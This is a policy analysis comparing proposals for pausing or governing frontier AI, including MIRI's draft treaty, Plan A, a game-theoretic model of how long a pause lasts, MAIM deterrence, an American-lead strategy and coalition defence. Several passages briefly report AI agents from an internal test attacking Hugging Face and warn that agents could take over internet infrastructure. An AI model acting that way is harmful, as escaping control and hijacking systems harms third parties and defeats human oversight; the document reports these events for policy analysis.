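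80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, gives the plan's four principles. Governments would ban sudden leaps driven by AI that does its own research. Companies would publish how they train their models, though conversations with customers would stay private. Other companies and countries would be allowed to catch up. If the deal collapsed, the parties would destroy the data centres built since it began.

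During the pause, expert-level AI systems would work in guarded data centres on making their successors safe, and AI from other companies and countries would monitor their work. The pause could continue past 2040 if they had not solved the problem by then. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a blogger who wrote parts of the plan, gives three reasons why the plan's writers still prefer to set an end date. Arms control agreements tend to collapse within a few decades, a longer pause would give a hidden project more time to succeed, and dangerous training might eventually need no more than a university's computers.

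The project puts the chance that governments will do something like this at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo estimates about a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Training above 10²⁴ calculations; research towards superintelligence | Runaway automated research; any system above a rising ceiling |
| Duration | Until developers can build superintelligence safely, possibly decades | From 2029 to about 2040, with a full pause from 2035 |
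| Decisions | An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China | Each government regulates its own companies; the two raise the ceiling together |
| Enforcement | Sanctions, export controls and, as a last resort, disruption of forbidden projects | Destruction of data centres built after the deal |

### Who would hold the power?

Under MIRI's draft, two governments could decide which AI research is legal anywhere in the world. Scher and colleagues admit that the draft creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", although they think the current AI race creates more. The ban on research is the part most open to abuse, and the council could widen it later.

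Plan A relies on openness and competition to prevent this. If many companies in many countries have equally good models and publish how they made them, no government or company can easily gain a monopoly. But it is unclear who would settle disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on an online forum, argues that the plan has no procedure for making decisions and so is only half a deal. Suppose American evaluators judged that the ceiling could safely rise and Chinese evaluators disagreed. If both governments had to agree, either could block the change, perhaps to win trade concessions.

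Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* suggests that openness would itself help to make the rules, because people could learn which practices are dangerous and stop them. Openness could settle an argument about what a model can do, but not one about how much risk is acceptable or whether a country that is behind should have time to catch up first.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan gives the United States China's ability to direct industry and makes China as open to audit as the United States. Friedman argues that outside evaluators can make up for officials' lack of expertise but can't supply legal authority. The White House accord of September 2026 has this weakness, since it provides for auditors but no means of compelling the companies.

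The plan's ending would also concentrate power. Astral Codex Ten describes a handover around 2040, when AI systems that everyone trusts would get the final say over the most dangerous decisions, including the use of nuclear missiles. Elected leaders would still set policy, but an AI could refuse an order to launch. This would contradict the Lima statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

### What would people give up?

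Under MIRI's draft, the world would forgo whatever benefits better AI would have brought in the meantime, which could include decades of medical advances. The United States would also give up its lead, and companies and financial markets would suffer losses, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

Plan A argues that most of this loss can be avoided. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, told Semafor. Semafor also reports that people who want faster AI development have criticised the idea. In Plan A's scenario, the American economy grows so fast under the ceiling that governments have to limit it to one doubling a year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs, and everyone lives well on a dividend from AI. If AI brought only modest improvements in the 2040s, a pause would give up some of them to avoid a danger that was never close. Astral Codex Ten concedes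 that the whole argument would then be wrong.

Fast growth also brings back the problem of relative gains. If two equal economies grew by 150 and 100 per cent a year, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor. An agreement that began with AI safety would end up regulating how fast each country's economy may grow, which goes far beyond what either government has been willing to discuss.

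### Could enforcement start a war?

The main danger in MIRI's draft is its last resort against outsiders, which is to "disrupt" their projects. That could mean a cyberattack or an air strike, and a nuclear-armed target might retaliate. The coalition could also be mistaken about a project, as American officials were about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

Plan A tries to make enforcement less violent by arranging it in advance. Each side would control a switch that could disable the other's new data centres, or the two would build them in third countries. For example, American data centres might stand in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or attacking the other's territory. The term for this in Kokotajlo's interview is "mutually assured compute destruction". Both governments would consent to it beforehand, whereas deterrence by sabotage needs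 no agreement.

The threat becomes less believable as the plan succeeds. If AI did nearly all the work by 2036, losing the new data centres could stop food deliveries and close hospitals. A government that suspected a breach might hesitate to cause such damage, especially if its rival could do the same in return. A government that feared losing its own data centres in a crisis over Taiwan might use its switch first. Hackers could also trigger a switch, or make a false alarm look real.

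### The time left to answer a cheat

Kokotajlo wants to destroy the new data centres because, if a pause collapsed, rivals could otherwise race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. Most forecasts of a rush at the end of a pause are based on this build-up of compute. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, shows in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) that the build-up causes problems even while both countries comply.

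In Gan's main example, a follower is six months behind the leader. The follower does some research of its own, but about 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of ideas to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

Now suppose both sides pause but keep adding chips, so that compute doubles every six months. Research capacity doubles only every year because research has diminishing returns. A follower that secretly restarts at the beginning of the pause still needs 12 months to catch the frozen leader, but one that waits until month 24 needs only 5.74 months. The visible gap between their models is the same at month 24, but the leader has less than half the time to respond.

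Gan then asks whether both governments would still want the agreement. Four quantities matter:

- *w*, the response window, is the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart;
- *m* is the amount of monitoring, measured by how many times a month inspectors would expect to find a secret programme;
- *η* is what each country pays for one unit of monitoring;
- *C*, *T* and *R* are a country's payoffs when both pause, when it breaks out successfully, and when both race.

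In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause (*C*) and 1 if both race (*R*). If only one advances, it gets 3.2 (*T*) and the country that waits gets 0.6. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the simple race between two governments, but Gan builds the payoffs from smaller parts. Survival is worth 1 and control over the future is worth 4, and the countries split control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause and 40 per cent if both race. Pausing subtracts 0.2 from a country's payoff and racing subtracts 0.8. If both pause, each has a 90 per cent chance of getting 3 (1 for survival and 2 for half of control), so its payoff is 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

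Inspectors find a cheat within the window with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). If they find it in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only the racing payoff. Cheating is not worth it when

*m* ≥ *ξ*/*w*, where *ξ* = ln[(*T* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)].

Here *ξ* measures the temptation to break out, and equals ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. But no government will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement, so *m* can be at most (*C* − *R*)/*η*. Both conditions hold only when

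*w* ≥ *ηξ*/(*C* − *R*).

The right-hand side is the critical window, the shortest response time at which restraint can last. Gan sets *η* at 27, which gives a window of 27 × 0.383/1.5 = 6.89 months. If the two countries had different payoffs, each condition would have to hold for both.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
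|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.638 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.491 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.299 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.044 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.699 |

At month 12, when the window is 8.61 months, deterring cheating takes 0.383/8.61 = 0.0445 findings a month. This reduces the agreement's value to each country by 27 × 0.0445, or about 1.2, leaving 1.3, which is still better than the 1 it would get from racing. At month 18.9 the window reaches the critical 6.89 months, and the agreement is worth no more than racing. By month 24 the reduction has grown to 1.8 and the agreement is worth only 0.7. Inspectors could still deter cheating then, but neither government would think it worthwhile.

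Even before that date nothing guarantees restraint. If each government expects the other to race, both still will.

### What moves the date

| Change to the example | Last month in which restraint can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
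| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If it costs half as much, restraint lasts almost until the scheduled restart, which comes after 36 months in Gan's example. Joint safety research also helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and each government will pay more for inspections.

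Rivals with more equal compute have less time, because a follower with plenty of chips doesn't depend on copying the leader. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, which is shorter than the critical window. The two countries are now far from equal in chips, but a pause would become harder to sustain if China closed the gap.

Plan A is meant to make the rivals more equal by publishing research and letting others catch up. Gan finds that halving the rate at which ideas spread would lengthen the follower's catch-up time by 2.9 months, while halving the growth of its research capacity would add 1.3 months. Openness shortens the catch-up time, though it also helps safety research and makes secret work easier to recognise.

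Greater fear of catastrophe does not always make an agreement stronger either. Gan's payoffs assume milder risks than the rest of the model. The rest of the model gives a race between the two countries an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart and join the race, so its threat to respond is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and restraint holds only from month 6.1 to 10.4. If the risk is much lower, the agreement benefits each country too little to justify inspections, and at the standard inspection cost it fails almost at once.

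### Would Plan A last five years?

Gan calls the result a test that Plan A must pass, but does not say whether it does. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as restraint can hold in the main example. Whether restraint lasted the full pause would depend on the cost of monitoring, the speed of response and any commitments on safety research.

The example also freezes AI at an earlier stage, when it can automate the engineering of AI systems. Plan A pauses it later, at the level of top experts, where Gan assumes that the same compute drives research ten times as fast, so a breakout from that level could leave much less time.

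On the other hand, Plan A would slow the growth of compute. For two equally capable countries, Gan shows that restraint can last until month

(1/*γ*) ln[(e^(*γΔ*) − 1)/(e^(*γW*) − 1)],

where *γ* is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, *W* is the critical window and *Δ* is the lead, in months of full-speed progress, that would make a breakout decisive. When compute doubles every six months and a 12-month lead is decisive, that gives 12.4 months. If compute doubled once a year, as the plan's cap on growth might allow, the same formula would give about 22 months. To reach 60, compute could double only about once every three years.

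Plan A's best defence is its audits. In Gan's scenario, the cheating side uses its full research programme, including chips added during the pause, but under Plan A those chips would sit in data centres that the rival inspects. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two governments could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

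Gan's equations give a similar answer, although the paper does not make this calculation. A country that hid 1.5 per cent of its chips, added none and used all the hidden chips for research would need about 15 years to make the progress that its full programme would make in 18 months. If it hid 5 per cent, it would need about eight years, which is less than the eleven years between the deal and the restart. The difference matters because Koopmanschap and Barten's count of the world's chips leaves about 5 per cent unaccounted for. Plan A also expects the monitoring equipment to be ready within one or two years, while Harack and colleagues allowed five years for checks on data centres.

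Several of Gan's assumptions affect the result as much as these choices do. The payoffs are invented, because no evidence shows how governments value survival and control. The forecasts of catastrophe come from the AI Futures Project itself, so the model is not an independent check on the dangers the plan is meant to avert. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise false alarms, and that inspections cost money but reveal no military secrets. The last assumption leaves out the problem that Coe and Vaynman consider central to arms control.

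Gan also treats being overtaken as a disaster in itself. In the main example, if the follower cheats from the first day and nobody responds for 36 months, the leader still reaches expert-level AI first, in month 39.6. The time until the follower overtakes the leader therefore matters only if a temporary lead is useful, for instance to attack or to extract concessions.

The benefits of a pause also depend on whether the first country to finish can make the other's AI harmless. If it can, Gan finds that a 24-month pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent. If the follower instead carries on until it finishes too, the chance after the same pause is 79 per cent.

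### Where the security floor gives way

An agreement can deter a rival that weighs the risks and gains of cheating, yet leave an honest party badly exposed if the rival cheats anyway. In Gan's example, such cheating would succeed 68 per cent of the time at the minimum level of monitoring. To cut that to 10 per cent at the start of the pause, each country would have to spend about 5.2 (in the example's units) on monitoring, twice what the whole agreement is worth.

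Gan's payoffs can serve as a rough measure of security. A country that keeps the agreement while its rival cheats gets 0.6 if the breakout succeeds and 1 if inspectors find it in time. That averages 0.73 before monitoring costs, compared with 1 from racing. At the start of the pause, a country does at least as well inside the agreement as by racing if the chance that its rival will cheat is 36 per cent or less. That limit falls to 17 per cent by month 12 and about 2 per cent by month 18. A country would therefore need almost complete confidence in its rival long before the agreement became too burdensome to keep.

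Some terms of the two proposals meet this standard well. Each side can use its own intelligence gathering to lower the risk of an undetected breach without having to trust the other. A ceiling that both governments raise together gives China, which is behind, a better prospect than losing the race. The United States has less to gain because it would give up its lead, and the ceiling meets the standard for Washington only if Washington believes that an uncontrolled race would endanger the winner too. Foreign control over a country's data centres would require a much larger concession, since the rival could shut them down even when nobody had cheated.

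A country that limits its own companies first also risks being overtaken. In 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo says he now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress depends largely on American progress. Gan's model partly supports that premise, but in the model, if the leader stopped alone, the follower would overtake it in 12 months.

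A badly designed slowdown could increase the danger. In Gan's model, a domestic rule that slowed companies whenever the monthly risk got too high would raise the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent. This is because most of the delay would come near the end, when systems would be very capable and the follower could catch up. A rule that limited capability research to 5 per cent of compute throughout, with 25 per cent for safety and the rest for customers, would lower the chance to 41 per cent. It would also keep the United States ahead, but at its narrowest the American lead would leave only four and a half months to respond.

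## What do those who doubt cooperation propose instead?

Under every proposed treaty, part of a government's security would depend on a rival's good behaviour. Strategists who find that too risky would rather rely on something their own side controls, such as a technological lead, a group of allies or the ability to sabotage a dangerous project. Countries that can't win the AI race themselves can try to influence the two that might, the United States and China.

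### Deterrence by sabotage

The best-known plan for deterrence is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

Those who doubt cooperation propose relying on deterrence. They argue that if one great power came close to building superintelligence, the others would sabotage the project. That power might use the system to build weapons that cancel nuclear deterrence, or it might lose control of the system, and either would threaten everyone else. The other powers could start by spying and secretly tampering with training runs, move on to cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, and finally fire missiles. If every government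 expects this, none has much reason to make a bid for dominance.

Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and might turn a lead of months into one that no rival could close.

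Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage requires very little trust. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer it to a moratorium, which they think no one could enforce, and to a crash programme to win the race, which they think rivals would notice and attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage is possible today because leading data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could interrupt the supply of chips for months or years.

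But a government has to know when to strike. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it could. Monitoring chips and data centres reveals little about better algorithms, which is partly why DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. A breakthrough may happen faster than spies can report it, and dozens of scattered research sites are harder to watch than one. Spying can also make matters worse, since an agent who learns how far a rival has come may be able to steal the method too.

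Arnold fears that Washington might see a bid for dominance when China is only stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, or might miss a real bid. A calculation with invented numbers shows how hard it is to avoid both mistakes. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a rival is making such a bid.

| When the government strikes | Real bids it stops | Chance of a false alarm in a year without a bid | Share of strikes that hit a real bid |
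|---|---|---|---|
| On early signs | 90% | 10% | 32% |
| On strong evidence | 50% | 1% | 72% |

About two in three strikes made on early signs hit an innocent project, but a government that waits for strong evidence fails to stop half the real bids. Successful deterrence raises the share of early strikes that are mistaken. If it cut the chance of a real bid to 1 per cent, that share would exceed nine in ten.

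Hendrycks and Khoja reply that bad intelligence would cause the same mistakes in a race towards superintelligence without MAIM. They add that spy agencies will watch rival laboratories anyway, that inspections could give them better information, and that in most forecasts a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence. A threat can also work without an exact trigger. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested which attacks would provoke one.

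The first part of this reply is fair but doesn't settle the matter, because a doctrine changes what governments do. Hendrycks and Khoja want international norms to become more accepting of attacks on AI projects, and such norms would also make a mistaken attack easier to justify. The events of 2026 also raise doubts about observation. OpenAI took nine days to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a foreign agency is unlikely to have known sooner.

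The trigger may also arrive gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja draw their line at fully autonomous research, but Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI's growing ability to build its successors has been speeding up progress since roughly this summer. A Chinese general would have to decide how little human involvement in the research would justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that any threat to destroy data centres rests on the assumption that outsiders can detect some level of progress at which an attack would still come in time.

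Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives up its programme loses about as much as one whose rivals destroy it, so it might as well try. Let success be worth *V*, giving up be worth 0, and a failed attempt cost *c*. A state will then try unless sabotage succeeds with a probability of at least

*V*/(*V* + *c*).

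If *V* is 100 and *c* is only 5, sabotage has to work more than 95 per cent of the time. If an attempt could also lead to war, raising *c* to 50, a success rate of two thirds is enough. Much of the deterrence therefore comes from the fear of escalation, which is an uncomfortable basis for stability.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state determined to continue would have to protect its data centres at great expense, which would slow it down and reveal its intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such protection is dangerous because, once a project can withstand hackers and saboteurs, rivals can threaten it only with missiles. The paper also expects deterrence to slow AI down without stopping it for good. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that deterrence would only delay AI by some years, leaving time to build something more stable.

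All this would require the two sides to cooperate a good deal, and in its most stable form MAIM is an arms control agreement enforced by the threat of attack. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend talks about what would provoke an attack, a shared understanding of how attacks would escalate, and inspections. Neither side could protect its data centres too well, and both would have to build them away from cities. They would also need a channel for discussing incidents, because a stray American agent that damaged a Chinese data centre would look like the start of a sabotage campaign.

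MAIM offers China a way to prevent American dominance without relying on an American promise, and offers the United States the same protection against China. Whether it makes either country safer overall depends on the risk of false alarms. In the example above, a government that acts on early signs has a 53 per cent chance of attacking its rival at least once in five years. Waiting for strong evidence reduces this to 16 per cent, but neither power could easily call that level of risk a security floor.

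### A lasting American lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued since 2024 that democracies should stay ahead in AI. In his essay "Machines of Loving Grace", he proposed that a coalition of democracies secure its own chip supply, limit its adversaries' access to chips, and use AI to gain military superiority. The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that join, until even its rivals would do better to accept the same terms. A few months later, in "On DeepSeek and Export Controls", he argued that DeepSeek's success made chip controls more important. He also thought AI that improves AI might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

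Anthropic has argued the same in Washington. Chhabra (2025), who led the American delegation in Geneva before joining the company, told the Senate that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend the American lead.

In September 2026 Amodei added a call to slow down. The attack on Hugging Face had helped to persuade him. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a network of hijacked computers. His plan has three steps:

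- Outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

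According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would give companies more time to make each model safe, without halting training. He also backs tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment for China, better protection against model theft and action against unauthorised distillation.

The case for combining the two is that the lead alone may not provide enough time. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei's warning that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" and reports his condition that democracies slow down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects. If that lead is seven months, the average Epoch AI calculated in January, his condition would allow American companies a total delay of seven months, for instance by working at half speed for 14. But Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two", which is at least five months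 more than the lead would allow.

This calculation may be too pessimistic, because in Gan's model a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Two extra years would still require a longer lead or Chinese restraint. Amodei's chip limits are meant to lengthen the lead, and his third step is meant to secure Chinese restraint.

American officials can use up a lead safely only if they also know how long it is. If it were four months, the low end of Epoch AI's range, a seven-month delay would, by simple subtraction, leave China three months ahead. A strategy meant to avoid relying on China therefore works better if China lets Americans see what its laboratories are doing, but chip controls give China a reason to refuse.

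China's state-backed *Global Times* rejected the essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. The newspaper said Amodei's real aim was to hold back China's AI and shut China out of governing the technology, and that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. A tabloid editorial is not government policy, and within two weeks Xi had agreed in Washington to the new AI dialogue, though China gave up nothing by agreeing to talk.

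In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a freelance policy adviser objects to Amodei's language and doubts that China will negotiate after he has called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study which found that hostile descriptions of an adversary make the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but acknowledges that the study did not cover leaders. The plan's substance is probably a bigger obstacle than its tone. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would preserve "the United States' lead in AI", so in his third step he is asking China to slow down while it is behind and to stay behind.

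Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, does not expect China to accept permanent second place, and wants Washington to threaten to throttle trade unless Beijing agrees to a mutual slowdown. Such a threat could make a deal meet the security floor, because China would be no less secure inside the agreement than outside it, but only because Washington had made staying out worse. China could retaliate by cutting off mineral exports.

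Anthropic argued in May 2026 that a secure lead would make it easier to engage Chinese experts on safety. That agrees with Chris McGuire's view that China has little reason to accept limits while it expects to catch up. Bauschard replies that an overwhelming lead could make China think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects before the lead became permanent.

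Fearon argues that large, sudden shifts in power are the dangerous ones, which helps to decide between these proposals. A modest lead could therefore help negotiations, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage the durable advantage that Amodei described in 2025. Better protection against theft would also make that sabotage harder, and could leave China with only the more violent options.

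Bauschard also questions what would count as a lead in AI. The United States might have the better model while China has more robots and factories, and higher test scores don't give a country the capacity to build drones. This weakens the claim that falling slightly behind means military defeat. It also makes a small American lead less valuable, so the United States would lose less by trading it away.

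Chip limits are therefore compatible with global cooperation if Washington is open to trading its lead for verified restraint, but not if it must keep that lead. The United States has so far adopted only part of Amodei's plan. NDTV reports that Trump dismissed his call to slow down and said that "whoever wins AI wins".

### Defence by a coalition

Allies could also focus on surviving attacks that use AI. Philip Zelikow, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny propose this in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, which Stanford's Hoover Institution published in December 2024. At the time, Cuéllar headed the Carnegie Endowment and Matheny headed RAND. The paper calls on the United States to find out what frontier AI could do in hostile hands, and then to prepare defences with its allies and the companies that build the systems.

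Some of this already happens, as in Anthropic's project to fix software flaws with its Mythos model. A patched hospital network is safer whether the attacker is a Chinese agency, a criminal or a runaway AI agent, and patching it requires no agreement with Beijing.

A coalition can also try to protect itself by denying technology to outsiders. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Amodei's June 2026 essay as a proposal for an alliance of democracies that would wall itself off through supply chains and export controls. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that the dangers don't stop at the members' borders. A biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system that escaped control, would threaten people whatever their government's alliances.

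This objection is much stronger against restrictions than against defences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 groups try to use AI for an attack, 50 of them through models made in the coalition, and that safeguards stop 45 of those 50. If all 45 switch to an unrestricted model from elsewhere, the safeguards have achieved nothing. But better defences that defeat 60 per cent of attacks would stop 60 of the 100, wherever the models came from. Diseases are a harder case, because even a coalition with excellent vaccines can learn of an outbreak too late if it begins in a country that doesn't share data.

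Allies also have to rely on one another, but in June 2026 Washington suspended foreign access to some American models. A foreign hospital that depended on such a model for its defences could suddenly lose it. Allies would want guaranteed access before they gave up their own alternatives.

Coalition defence requires less of China and threatens it less than the other US-led plans, as long as the work really is defensive. Vaccines and disease monitoring don't make China less secure, but finding software flaws does, because until a flaw is fixed the coalition knows a way into every Chinese system that uses the same program. The coalition could reassure China by releasing each fix to everyone at the same time and keeping intelligence agencies out of the project, though China would have trouble confirming either.

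Schmidt helped to write both this plan and MAIM, but the two conflict. MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage, which deters only while each side's data centres stay vulnerable, and a coalition that gets good at stopping cyberattacks will protect its data centres as well as its hospitals. Washington and Beijing could agree to leave some facilities exposed, but that would take far more cooperation than either plan seems at first to require.

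### What middle powers can do

Other countries mostly can't deter or outpace the United States or China, and they may have limited time to gain influence. A July 2025 article in AI Frontiers' *Peace & Security* section warned that once the two leaders work out their path, others may have little room to choose their own. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, adds that other countries could lose influence over the rules if the two leaders treat AI mainly as a race.

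A country can instead stay neutral by buying technology from both powers, hosting data centres for both and joining neither side's restrictions. This keeps prices down and lets the country change suppliers if one makes political demands. But the best chips are American, and Washington's November rule makes them harder to get for several countries that had hoped to deal with both powers. India has also moved closer to Washington by joining Pax Silica.

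Neutral countries would be more useful to both powers if they offered something neither could provide alone. In 1986, for example, Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania offered to help monitor a halt to American and Soviet nuclear tests. Moscow welcomed the idea and Washington turned it down. A neutral country could make a similar offer today by hosting the data centre that Harack and colleagues propose for checking models, but both powers would still have to accept.

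Pooling money would give middle powers more independence. At $30,000 each, 10,000 H100 chips cost $300 million, or $30 million for each of ten countries, before buildings and electricity. With those chips, the group could train a model in under ten months using about 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several countries' rules and draft rules. Leading companies will keep training models with more computation than that, so the group would have to keep spending to stay near them.

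If middle powers built an independent model, they would also add a competitor to the race, which can make disaster more likely, as Armstrong and colleagues showed. If they pooled their money for testing and defence instead, they would gain expertise without making either leader hurry. They would still depend on foreign models but could judge them for themselves.

Finally, middle powers can press both leaders to accept limits. Ireland began campaigning at the United Nations against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958. The General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution in 1961, seven years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. Ireland's success shows that small countries can introduce a proposal early and keep it under discussion, but not that they can make great powers restrain themselves, because the superpowers had their own reasons to want fewer nuclear states.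 The leaders who signed Finland and Norway's call in September 2026 are attempting something similar for frontier AI.

Their economic power is harder to use equally against China and the United States. The Netherlands already keeps ASML's most advanced machines out of China. To put the same pressure on the United States, it would have to withhold them from the Taiwanese factories that make Nvidia's chips. Washington could retaliate, because ASML's machines depend on American parts, including light sources developed in California. Controlling access to markets and data centres is a better option, since a country can require the same safety test of every model that runs there.

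Equal conditions matter for the security floor. If a group of countries required tests only of Chinese models, or closed its data centres only to American companies, it would be taking a side. A common test does not weaken either power's security relative to its rival, as long as the testers keep their findings confidential. However, it would not cover models that a company uses only inside its own laboratory, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face came out of an internal test.
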